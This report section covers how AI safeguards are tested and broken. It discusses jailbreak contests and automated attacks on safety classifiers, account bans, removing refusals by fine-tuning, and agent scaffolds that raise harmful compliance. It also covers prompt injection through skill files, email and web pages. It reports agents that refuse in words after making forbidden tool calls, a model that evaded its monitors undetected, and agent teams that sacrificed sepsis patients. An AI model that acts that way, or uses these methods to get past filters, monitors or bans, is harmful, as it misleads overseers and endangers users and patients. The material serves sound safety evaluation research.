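Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to break a version that guarded against chemical weapons questions. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. A system can therefore hold out against one group for longer than another group needs to break a similar system.

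The earlier contest also uncovered a failure that testing the classifiers alone could not have found. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers. A programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after each flag. Such errors are a reason to attack the assembled product even when every part has done well in separate tests.

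Filters can also make successful attacks less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the disguised forms that two jailbreaks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filters this way is in effect using a weaker model. The difference between the two disguises suggests that someone may find one that reduces accuracy less.

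### What "no universal jailbreak" means

The production version of the successor system, which combines the probe with the separate classifier, guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No attack got answers to all eight at that level. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computing costs.

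On the previous generation of classifiers, red teamers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The rate fell from about 19 per million attempts to five per million, but the lower figure depends on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. If the new system were as weak as the old one, that many attempts would uncover about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would uncover one or none about 12% of the time. The Claude model behind the classifiers, the questions and the rewards also changed between the two tests. The new system is probably stronger, but these counts do not show by how much.

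Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon requires many correct steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful red teamer, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation ignores partial answers, which may be enough for some steps. It is also less reassuring if the attacker can find the missing answers elsewhere.

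If participants in a contest find no universal jailbreak, the system may still have many narrow ones, or a universal one that they lacked the time or skill to find. In the paid contest on an earlier two-stage version, no single jailbreak matched an unguarded model on all the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

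The UK government's AI Security Institute later built an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each attempt. The institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's system, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's. On biological misuse questions not used in the search, the average score for harmful detail against Anthropic's system rose from zero to 25.5%, and to 68% after some further work on the prompts. Against OpenAI's system, it reached 75.6%.

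The institute got past the models' own refusals with a basic human-written jailbreak, and it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. The filters therefore provided most of the protection for these questions. It had already been reasonable to conclude this from the many jailbreaks of models without filters, even though most of those jailbreaks would have failed against the filters.

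Companies differ greatly in how well they protect their models. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Attacks that work on those two models may still exist.

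### Account bans, query limits and patches

The UK institute ran its attack on OpenAI's classifier from accounts that were exempt from bans. The institute notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably have led to a ban. The experiment therefore also tested only part of the system, with the filter on and the account controls off. It shows that the classifier can be beaten, but not that an ordinary customer could have done so in the same way.

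If the filter flagged half of the 800,000 queries and the operator banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 4,000 accounts. If the operator instead limited each account to 1,000 messages a day, sending all the queries from one account would take more than two years. These limits are invented, and a determined attacker can open many accounts or buy stolen ones. In the red-teaming roadmap, Wang and colleagues therefore call for research on detecting people who run many accounts and on better ways to verify identity. They also argue that a realistic test of a closed model should limit the number of queries.

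UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations instead of judging each one separately. A long automated search leaves such a pattern even if no single message looks alarming. Anthropic's public contest offers some indirect support for this approach. The successful participants needed more than five days, during which Anthropic deliberately left its classifiers unchanged. Anthropic says that in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. The contest also made the attackers' task easier by grading their answers automatically, whereas a real attacker would have to find out whether the instructions worked.

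None of these tests compared the same attack with bans on and off, so the effect of bans has to be estimated. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains help with chemical weapons as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures are from November 2026. If attempts were independent and each account allowed ten before a ban, an attacker with one account would succeed about 13% of the time against Astra and 44% against Neon. An attacker with five accounts would succeed against Astra about 51% of the time. In practice, some attacks work much better than others, so a skilled attacker would need fewer attempts than the average suggests.

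Account bans do little to stop someone who develops a jailbreak elsewhere and then submits a finished prompt that triggers no flags. They are more useful against attackers who have to learn from many failed attempts on the target system.

Patching shortens how long a jailbreak works. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on it. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, which by the end of the month blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more innocent programming requests. The 99% figure applies to the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop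 a new one.

The case also shows that a jailbreak can succeed without giving an attacker much. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. In a draft severity scale published after the episode, Anthropic scores a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating however reliably it works, and a jailbreak's rating can fall as other tools catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people rate such findings. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, saying it was not a real jailbreak.

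Operators do not always patch known weaknesses. When FAR.AI tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, low-skill attackers succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts on every dangerous subject tested. *Security Stress Test* (2026) also reports that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. A test of the predecessor would have predicted this result, because nobody had fixed the weakness.

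## A language model without its refusal training

When testers switch off a chatbot's filters and account controls, the model is still trained to refuse harmful requests. For the gravest risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, developers often remove the refusals too. They test a helpful-only model, or they *fine-tune* a model (train it further) until it is as good as they can make it at the dangerous task. They want to know how much harm the model could help with if every safeguard failed.

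### The argument from inability

If a model cannot do a dangerous task even when it is willing, the quality of its safeguards matters much less for that task. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Refusals, filters and account controls only withhold help. They do not make the model more capable.
2. With the safeguards removed, the testers got as much help from the model as any attacker in the threat model could get.
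3. That much help is not enough to cause the harm in question.
4. Therefore no such attacker can get enough help from the public product, even if all its safeguards fail.

The argument uses the test result as an upper bound on the help an attacker could get from the model. The conclusion follows from the premises, but testers can rarely be sure that they got as much help as an attacker could. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. Under OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), testers should use the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding. If the company plans to release the weights, they should also consider fine-tuning. Even so, the framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real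 use. The argument therefore depends on a judgement about how far an attacker could improve on the testers' results.

If the helpful-only model *can* do the dangerous task, the result shows only that the product's safety depends on its safeguards.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

OpenAI used this kind of argument in 2025, when deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

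The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answering unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on a general science test. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and blocked the websites that held the solutions.

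The effect of removing refusals varied greatly between tests. On long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the other biology tests used harmless-looking questions that the released model already answered. Even the fine-tuned model was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

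Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model made any progress in the simulated computer networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

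Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, using a helpful-only version of o3 for biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on all the others. It scored about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests, but did worse at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which for biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

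This is an indirect argument from inability, because it depends on the earlier judgement about o3 being right. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, the same mistake would carry over to gpt-oss.

The ceiling also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live network would risk detection with every failure.

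They also list ways a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolding was simple. They did not restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Restoring them might have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model whose training data had not been filtered in the same way.

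### How much a test with prompts can miss

Testers could also try to elicit a model's abilities with jailbreaks alone, without changing its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how much jailbreaks can miss. It compared five attacks that change only the prompt with six *tampering* attacks, which change the model's weights or the numerical activity inside it.

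The main targets were 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each had gone through one of eight kinds of *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In this case, the knowledge was biology that could help someone make a weapon. An attack succeeded if it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%.

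| Unlearning method | Score before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who tried only prompts on the model trained with representation rerouting would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning brought most of it back with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. That little training could hardly have taught the model the subject, so the knowledge was probably there all along. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

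Che and colleagues then asked whether the success of tampering attacks could predict the success of prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks on each model matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which the researchers building the defences had not seen, on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gave a cautious estimate of the worst that prompts could do, but not a guaranteed upper limit. On the original model, as the table shows, the best prompt attack did slightly better than any tampering.

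A cautious estimate may still be a poor guide to which model is safer. After fine-tuning, every method in the table except TAR ended up between 57% and 71%, however well it had resisted prompts. Gentler tampering was more useful for comparing models. Disturbing the model's internal activity, deleting some of its weights, and fine-tuning it on harmless text tended to work best on the models that were weakest against prompts. Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

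These results come from a single small model. The 65 versions are mostly snapshots from eight training runs, so 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it would be for 65 unrelated models. The team repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine ready-made variants of the same model, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish whether the results of one attack predicted the results of the other.

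Elicitation can fall short in other ways. Removing refusals carelessly can make a model less skilled, and Wallace and colleagues had to adjust their training settings to avoid this. Testers can check for it by comparing scores on harmless questions before and after the removal. Jailbreaks are a particularly poor substitute for a helpful-only model because they can reduce accuracy, as happened with the disguised science questions put to Claude Opus 4. An attacker's tools may also add abilities that the testers' version lacked.

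Outside testers also may not know which safeguards are still on. *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous abilities in 12 models, found that some providers silently filter requests before returning an answer. Measured filtering rates ranged from zero to 78.6%. A tester who mistakes missing answers for inability will underestimate what the model can do, and the provider can later change the filter without changing the model.

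A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this in tests without being detected. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same score from gpt-oss would be, although the result does not show that Astra underperforms on purpose unprompted.

### One model with three levels of protection

Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, show how developers and outside testers now use these different versions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, received the model with several sets of safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a "railfree" version with neither refusals nor biology filters, another with refusal training but with the biology filters off, and the rest with the full safeguards of the public product.

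The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra showed what the model could do. On a test of whether an agent can get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences, it scored 69.8%, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 59% to 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The virology scores exclude any question that a model refused, so they measure ability rather than the help a public user would get.

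The version with only its filters off refused 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA screening, while earlier models tested in this state had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same advice could work for a dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request both before and after the update, so testing the finished product alone would have missed the fault.

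OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also assesses the model's capabilities and its safeguards in separate parts. Some of the tests now go well beyond answering questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one by the firm Sequitur Research that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms.

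EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, reached High for biology and chemistry and Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. Astra also reached High for its ability to speed up AI research, but Sol did not.

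OpenAI can no longer argue that these models are too weak to raise concerns about hacking or about help for novices in biology. It can still make that argument where a model stays below a threshold, as Sol does for AI research and both models do for the Critical level in biology.

### From test questions to a working laboratory

A high score does not show that the model would help a person succeed. A novice may ask the wrong question, fail to notice a wrong answer, or understand the instructions and still be unable to carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

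Over eight weeks, the participants tried to complete tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and worked without instructors. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models completed all three (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with the models more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

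Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The group with the models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

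The models do very well on written biology tests, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This may be partly because videos can show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and novices had little way to spot them.

The trial used models with their safety classifiers off but their refusal training presumably still active, so it did not test helpful-only models. The refusal training may have made little difference, since the tasks were harmless and gave the models few reasons to refuse. The trial did not test the worst case either. Its participants were novices with four hours of training in using the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against applying the result to newer models or to models connected to laboratory equipment. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real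 attacker would have to obtain.

Written tests therefore probably overstated what the models of 2025 could do for a novice. That is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to add safeguards. Written tests can also understate how much a model helps, because a person can ask again and correct the steps it gets wrong. A skilled biologist might get useful help from a model that fails many questions on its own.

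### Strong attackers and realistic ones

Testers have reason to fine-tune a closed chatbot and read its weights, even though its ordinary users can do neither. Engineers design buildings to carry several times their expected load, and Che and colleagues argue that a model should likewise face more stress in testing than in use. Testers also cannot try every prompt, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. If a model stays harmless even after fine-tuning, a user with only a text box is unlikely to make it dangerous.

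The objection to such tests is that no real attacker works under the same conditions, because users of a closed model face query limits, bans and patches. Unrealistic tests may lead a company to spend effort on weaknesses no customer can reach. But even Wang and colleagues, whose red-teaming roadmap calls for realistic threat models, accept that white-box attacks can help developers make a closed model more robust before release.

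Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different results. A failed white-box attack is strong evidence about the safety of a closed product if the testers tried hard, because the product's users have much less access to the model. If the attack succeeds, it is only weak evidence of what those users can do. For example, fine-tuning raised the score of the model with representation rerouting to 66%, while the best prompt attack had reached only 28%, even without filters or bans.

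Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples, which makes the distinction between closed and open models less clear. Zhou and colleagues note that attackers have used such services to remove refusals, and Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. A fine-tuning test is realistic for a product that offers this service, although the provider can still screen the uploaded examples.

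Wang and colleagues also argue that realistic tests of open models should assume a stronger attacker. Anyone with the weights can usually break a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a few steps. Many researchers have instead used the weights only to search for better jailbreak prompts. An open model that resists those prompts may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, which is simpler and is what a real attacker would choose.

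### Open and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the helpful-only version becomes one of the versions people use. Users can train away the model's refusals and run it on their own computers, without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. Wallace and colleagues point to several "uncensored" versions of open models that other people have already published. For someone using one of these, the full system is the model plus whatever software that person adds, so testing the helpful-only model is close to testing the full system.

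Developers have often tested only the version they meant to release. Wallace and colleagues criticise the developers of recent open releases for estimating possible harm from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Che and colleagues report that Meta did not mention tampering attacks in its published accounts of red teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3. A refusal rate measures only how the unmodified model responds, and people who intend serious harm have every reason to modify it.

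A developer also cannot recall or patch a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI therefore gave particular weight to *marginal* risk, which is how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do with other models. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

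Several releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if the marginal risk of each is small. For example, if each new open model scores three points higher than the last, ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to consider absolute risk as well.

A thief who copied Astra's weights could run the model without the account checks and the two-stage monitor, and could fine-tune it to remove the refusals, much as anyone can with an open model. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them. Its rules for a model at the Critical level require safeguards even when only OpenAI's own staff use the model. The helpful-only tests indicate how much a thief would gain. The likelihood of theft depends on the company's security, which no test of the model can measure.

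## A chat model without its tools and scaffolding

Filters and refusal training protect a chatbot, so testing it without them tends to make it look more dangerous than it is. Testing a model without its tools and scaffolding can make the full system look safer than it is. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 12 of 100 harmful requests as a chatbot. When researchers connected the same model to a web browser and gave it much the same requests, it attempted 74.

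### What scaffolding adds

Unlike a chatbot, which answers in one pass, an agent works in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model picks an action, the scaffolding carries it out and reports the result, and the model picks the next action. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages, from reading the request to checking the agent's own output. Many agents also keep memory between sessions.

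In an agent, the model's system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer, is longer than in a chat because it lists the available actions. Web pages, emails and files arrive in the same input as the user's request. The model makes many small decisions instead of one large one, and its outputs are actions, such as sending an email, that may take effect before a person can stop them.

### GPT-4o with a browser

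Kumar, Lau and colleagues (*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, 2024) wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents and paired each with a version for a chatbot. One task was to send an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number. For 77 of the tasks, they built imitation websites so that nothing reached real people. They ran eight models, all now old, in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each model had attempted the harm.

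| Model | Chatbot | Browser agent | Browser agent, best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 67% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 25% | 74% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 13% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 11% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% | 75% |

The last column counts a task if the agent attempted it after the plain request or any of four jailbreaks. The chatbots received only the plain request, so the browser's effect on GPT-4o is the rise from 12% to 74%, not to 100%. That rise also includes the effect of some rewording, because the researchers had to add details that an agent needs, such as an email address.

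Long inputs alone do not explain the result. When Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request, GPT-4o's rate fell to 8%, and only Gemini's rose.

### Adding the parts one at a time

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o alone and added the parts of OpenHands in stages. At each stage they made ten harmful requests, three times each, and people judged the responses.

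| Version of the system | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| With the user's goal copied into the system prompt | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |
| With a list of actions as well, chosen one step at a time | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| With web pages and a record of past actions as well | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |

The complete agent therefore failed to refuse 14 times out of 30, which the paper reports as a jailbreak rate of 46.6%. It completed the harmful task ten times.

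The parts interact, so the drops do not measure how much each part contributes in general. The list of actions made no difference until the user's goal was in the system prompt. Once it was, refusals fell by six when the agent chose actions one at a time and by three when it planned them all in advance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may lose track of the steps' combined effect. The agent also rephrased each request before acting on it, and refusals rose from 16 to 20 when the researchers removed that stage.

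Three tries at the same request tend to give similar results, so the 14 failures could come from as few as five requests. The drop from 30 refusals to 16 is probably real, but the experiment is too small to rank the parts reliably.

The imitation websites also made the agent look less willing to do harm, and better at it, than it was on real sites. There, it clearly refused only three times in 30, but it completed just one harmful task because real pages are harder to use.

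### Refusals that did not last

Adding a coding agent has a smaller and less consistent effect. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for malicious programs, with and without the OpenHands agent. They report that the agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average, which is the mean of the seven models' separate ratios. The average rate rose from 31% to 45%, a factor of about 1.4. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 35% to 72.5%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 34% to 15%.

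GPT-4.1's fall may be due to how the test was run. The agent still agreed to help in about 35% of cases, but it often stopped to ask a question. Because the experiment was automated, nobody gave the answer that a real attacker would have given.

In the logs, a model would refuse, the scaffold would send its standard message telling it to continue, and the model would then plan the program as an "educational" example and build it over several steps. This may explain why the other rates rose. A chat test ends at the first refusal. Kumar and colleagues saw browser agents apologise several times in a row and then carry out the task anyway.

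All three studies relied mainly on OpenHands, so they are weaker evidence about scaffolding in general than three independent results would be. Results depend on the scaffold. For the same openly malicious requests, GPT-4.1's success rate was 15% in OpenHands and 29% in another scaffold, SWE-Agent.

### Models from 2026

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested newer models in five scientific research scaffolds. They put 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model alone and in each scaffold, and counted a request as successful if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. The DrugAgent scaffold raised the share of successful requests from 2% to 72% for GPT-5.2. The increase was 46 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and zero for GPT-6-Luna, and no other scaffold raised the share for GPT-6-Luna either. The problem seems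 to be shrinking, at least for plain requests.

Scaffolding can still make a model more vulnerable to determined attackers. Lee and colleagues also used an automated attack that rewrites a request based on the target's previous answers. It succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone and 38% to 60% of the time against GPT-5.5 in the five scaffolds. For GPT-6-Luna, the rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. They ran this attack only once, and the rise from 2% to 8% is a difference of just three requests, but the larger increases are too big to dismiss. One scaffold, CACTUS, made GPT-5.2 safer, cutting the attack's success rate from 56% to 36%. Nobody has yet established which parts of these scaffolds cause the changes.

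A model may also refuse in words after it has acted. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for handling sensitive data, such as patient records, and asked them to misuse the tools. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them. Anyone who read only the final answers would have counted all 266 runs as safe. Some of the calls may have been attempts to look at the data before deciding, which does little harm if the model then doesn't disclose it, but exporting a document can do harm even if the model refuses afterwards.

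*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompts a model refused in text-only chat led to violations in up to 85% of cases once the model had tools. The 0% violation rate in chat was partly unavoidable, since a model without tools cannot misuse them.

In *SafePro* (2026), a test of agents doing professional work, models were better at identifying unsafe instructions when asked to judge them than at declining the same kind of instructions when acting as agents. A chat test of whether a model recognises dangerous requests may therefore measure knowledge that the agent does not use.

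### Prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, as in the attacks described so far. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger.

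Testing the chat model alone cannot reveal this failure, because the tester types every word the model receives. The test gives a failure rate of zero regardless of how often the agent fails.

Results for one kind of agent may not apply to another, even when both run on the same model. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as browser agents, and none of 140 multi-step attacks succeeded. Developers have worked hard to protect browser agents from injections, and Saban cites Anthropic's figures for one browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. But when the two models ran as coding agents, the most effective hand-written attacks succeeded 100% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 79% on GPT-5.4.

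Saban concludes that developers have hardened these models mainly for browsing, but the attacks also differed. The coding attacks arrived in *skill files*, which give an agent directions for a type of task, and an agent has more reason to obey a skill file than a notice on a web page. *ClawSafety* (2026) supports this explanation. Across the models it tested, injections succeeded 69.4% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages.

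*ClawSafety* also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two scaffolds. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in OpenClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, a modest difference overall, but the results for individual channels changed more. Skill files were the most dangerous channel in OpenClaw, at 55% compared with 45% for email, while email was the most dangerous in Nanobot, at 62.5% compared with 50% for skill files. A company that tested the model in OpenClaw but deployed it in Nanobot would have defended the wrong channel first. Some models are less sensitive to the change of scaffold. In one comparison from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.8% of the time in Claude Code and 10.2% in OpenClaw.

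### Teams of agents

A single agent can itself be a component of a larger system. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. They did not attack the agents. They tested whether a team would make the same choices as an individual when safety conflicted with cost.

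In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average spending to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

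Teams tended to sacrifice the patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. Neither a model's score when working alone nor its gap on another task would have predicted these results.

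Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager had assigned each programmer one module. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence is slightly weaker than that figure suggests, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap on the news task.

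Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and to make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. The study covers only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

### Permissions, approvals and the direction of the error

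The remedy for teams changed the organisation around the model, not the model itself. Scaffolding can protect single agents in the same way. Cartagena and Teixeira repeated their tests with rules that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed private data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but under a neutral system prompt, the share of runs in which private data reached the answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Counting only attempts would have missed this benefit.

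Permissions can also limit what an agent can reach. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents, reports that the makers of the agent Browser Use acknowledged that protecting against prompt injection requires measures such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with few privileges. Another option is to require human approval. Shahriar and colleagues describe four levels of autonomy, ranging from systems that only make recommendations, through systems that need approval at critical points, to systems that act alone from start to finish. The same model can run at any of these levels.

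A pause before acting may help even when no person is involved. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) compares two coding agents running the same model on identical files containing a hidden attack. Claude Code, which has a checkpoint before it executes anything, detected the attack in all ten runs. Copilot CLI, which runs commands and reports afterwards, detected it in nine of 30. On a variant of the attack, Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code because its system prompt put more emphasis on security.

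Instructions alone can make a large difference, but not reliably. When Saha and colleagues told coding agents to check the request and the existing files for possible harm before starting, the share of malicious tasks they agreed to fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four models and hardly changed for a fifth. Safeguards also reduce usefulness. *SafeHarness* (2026) tested one set of protections in three scaffolds, and the scaffold with the lowest attack success rate also blocked the most actions and had the largest drop in completed tasks.

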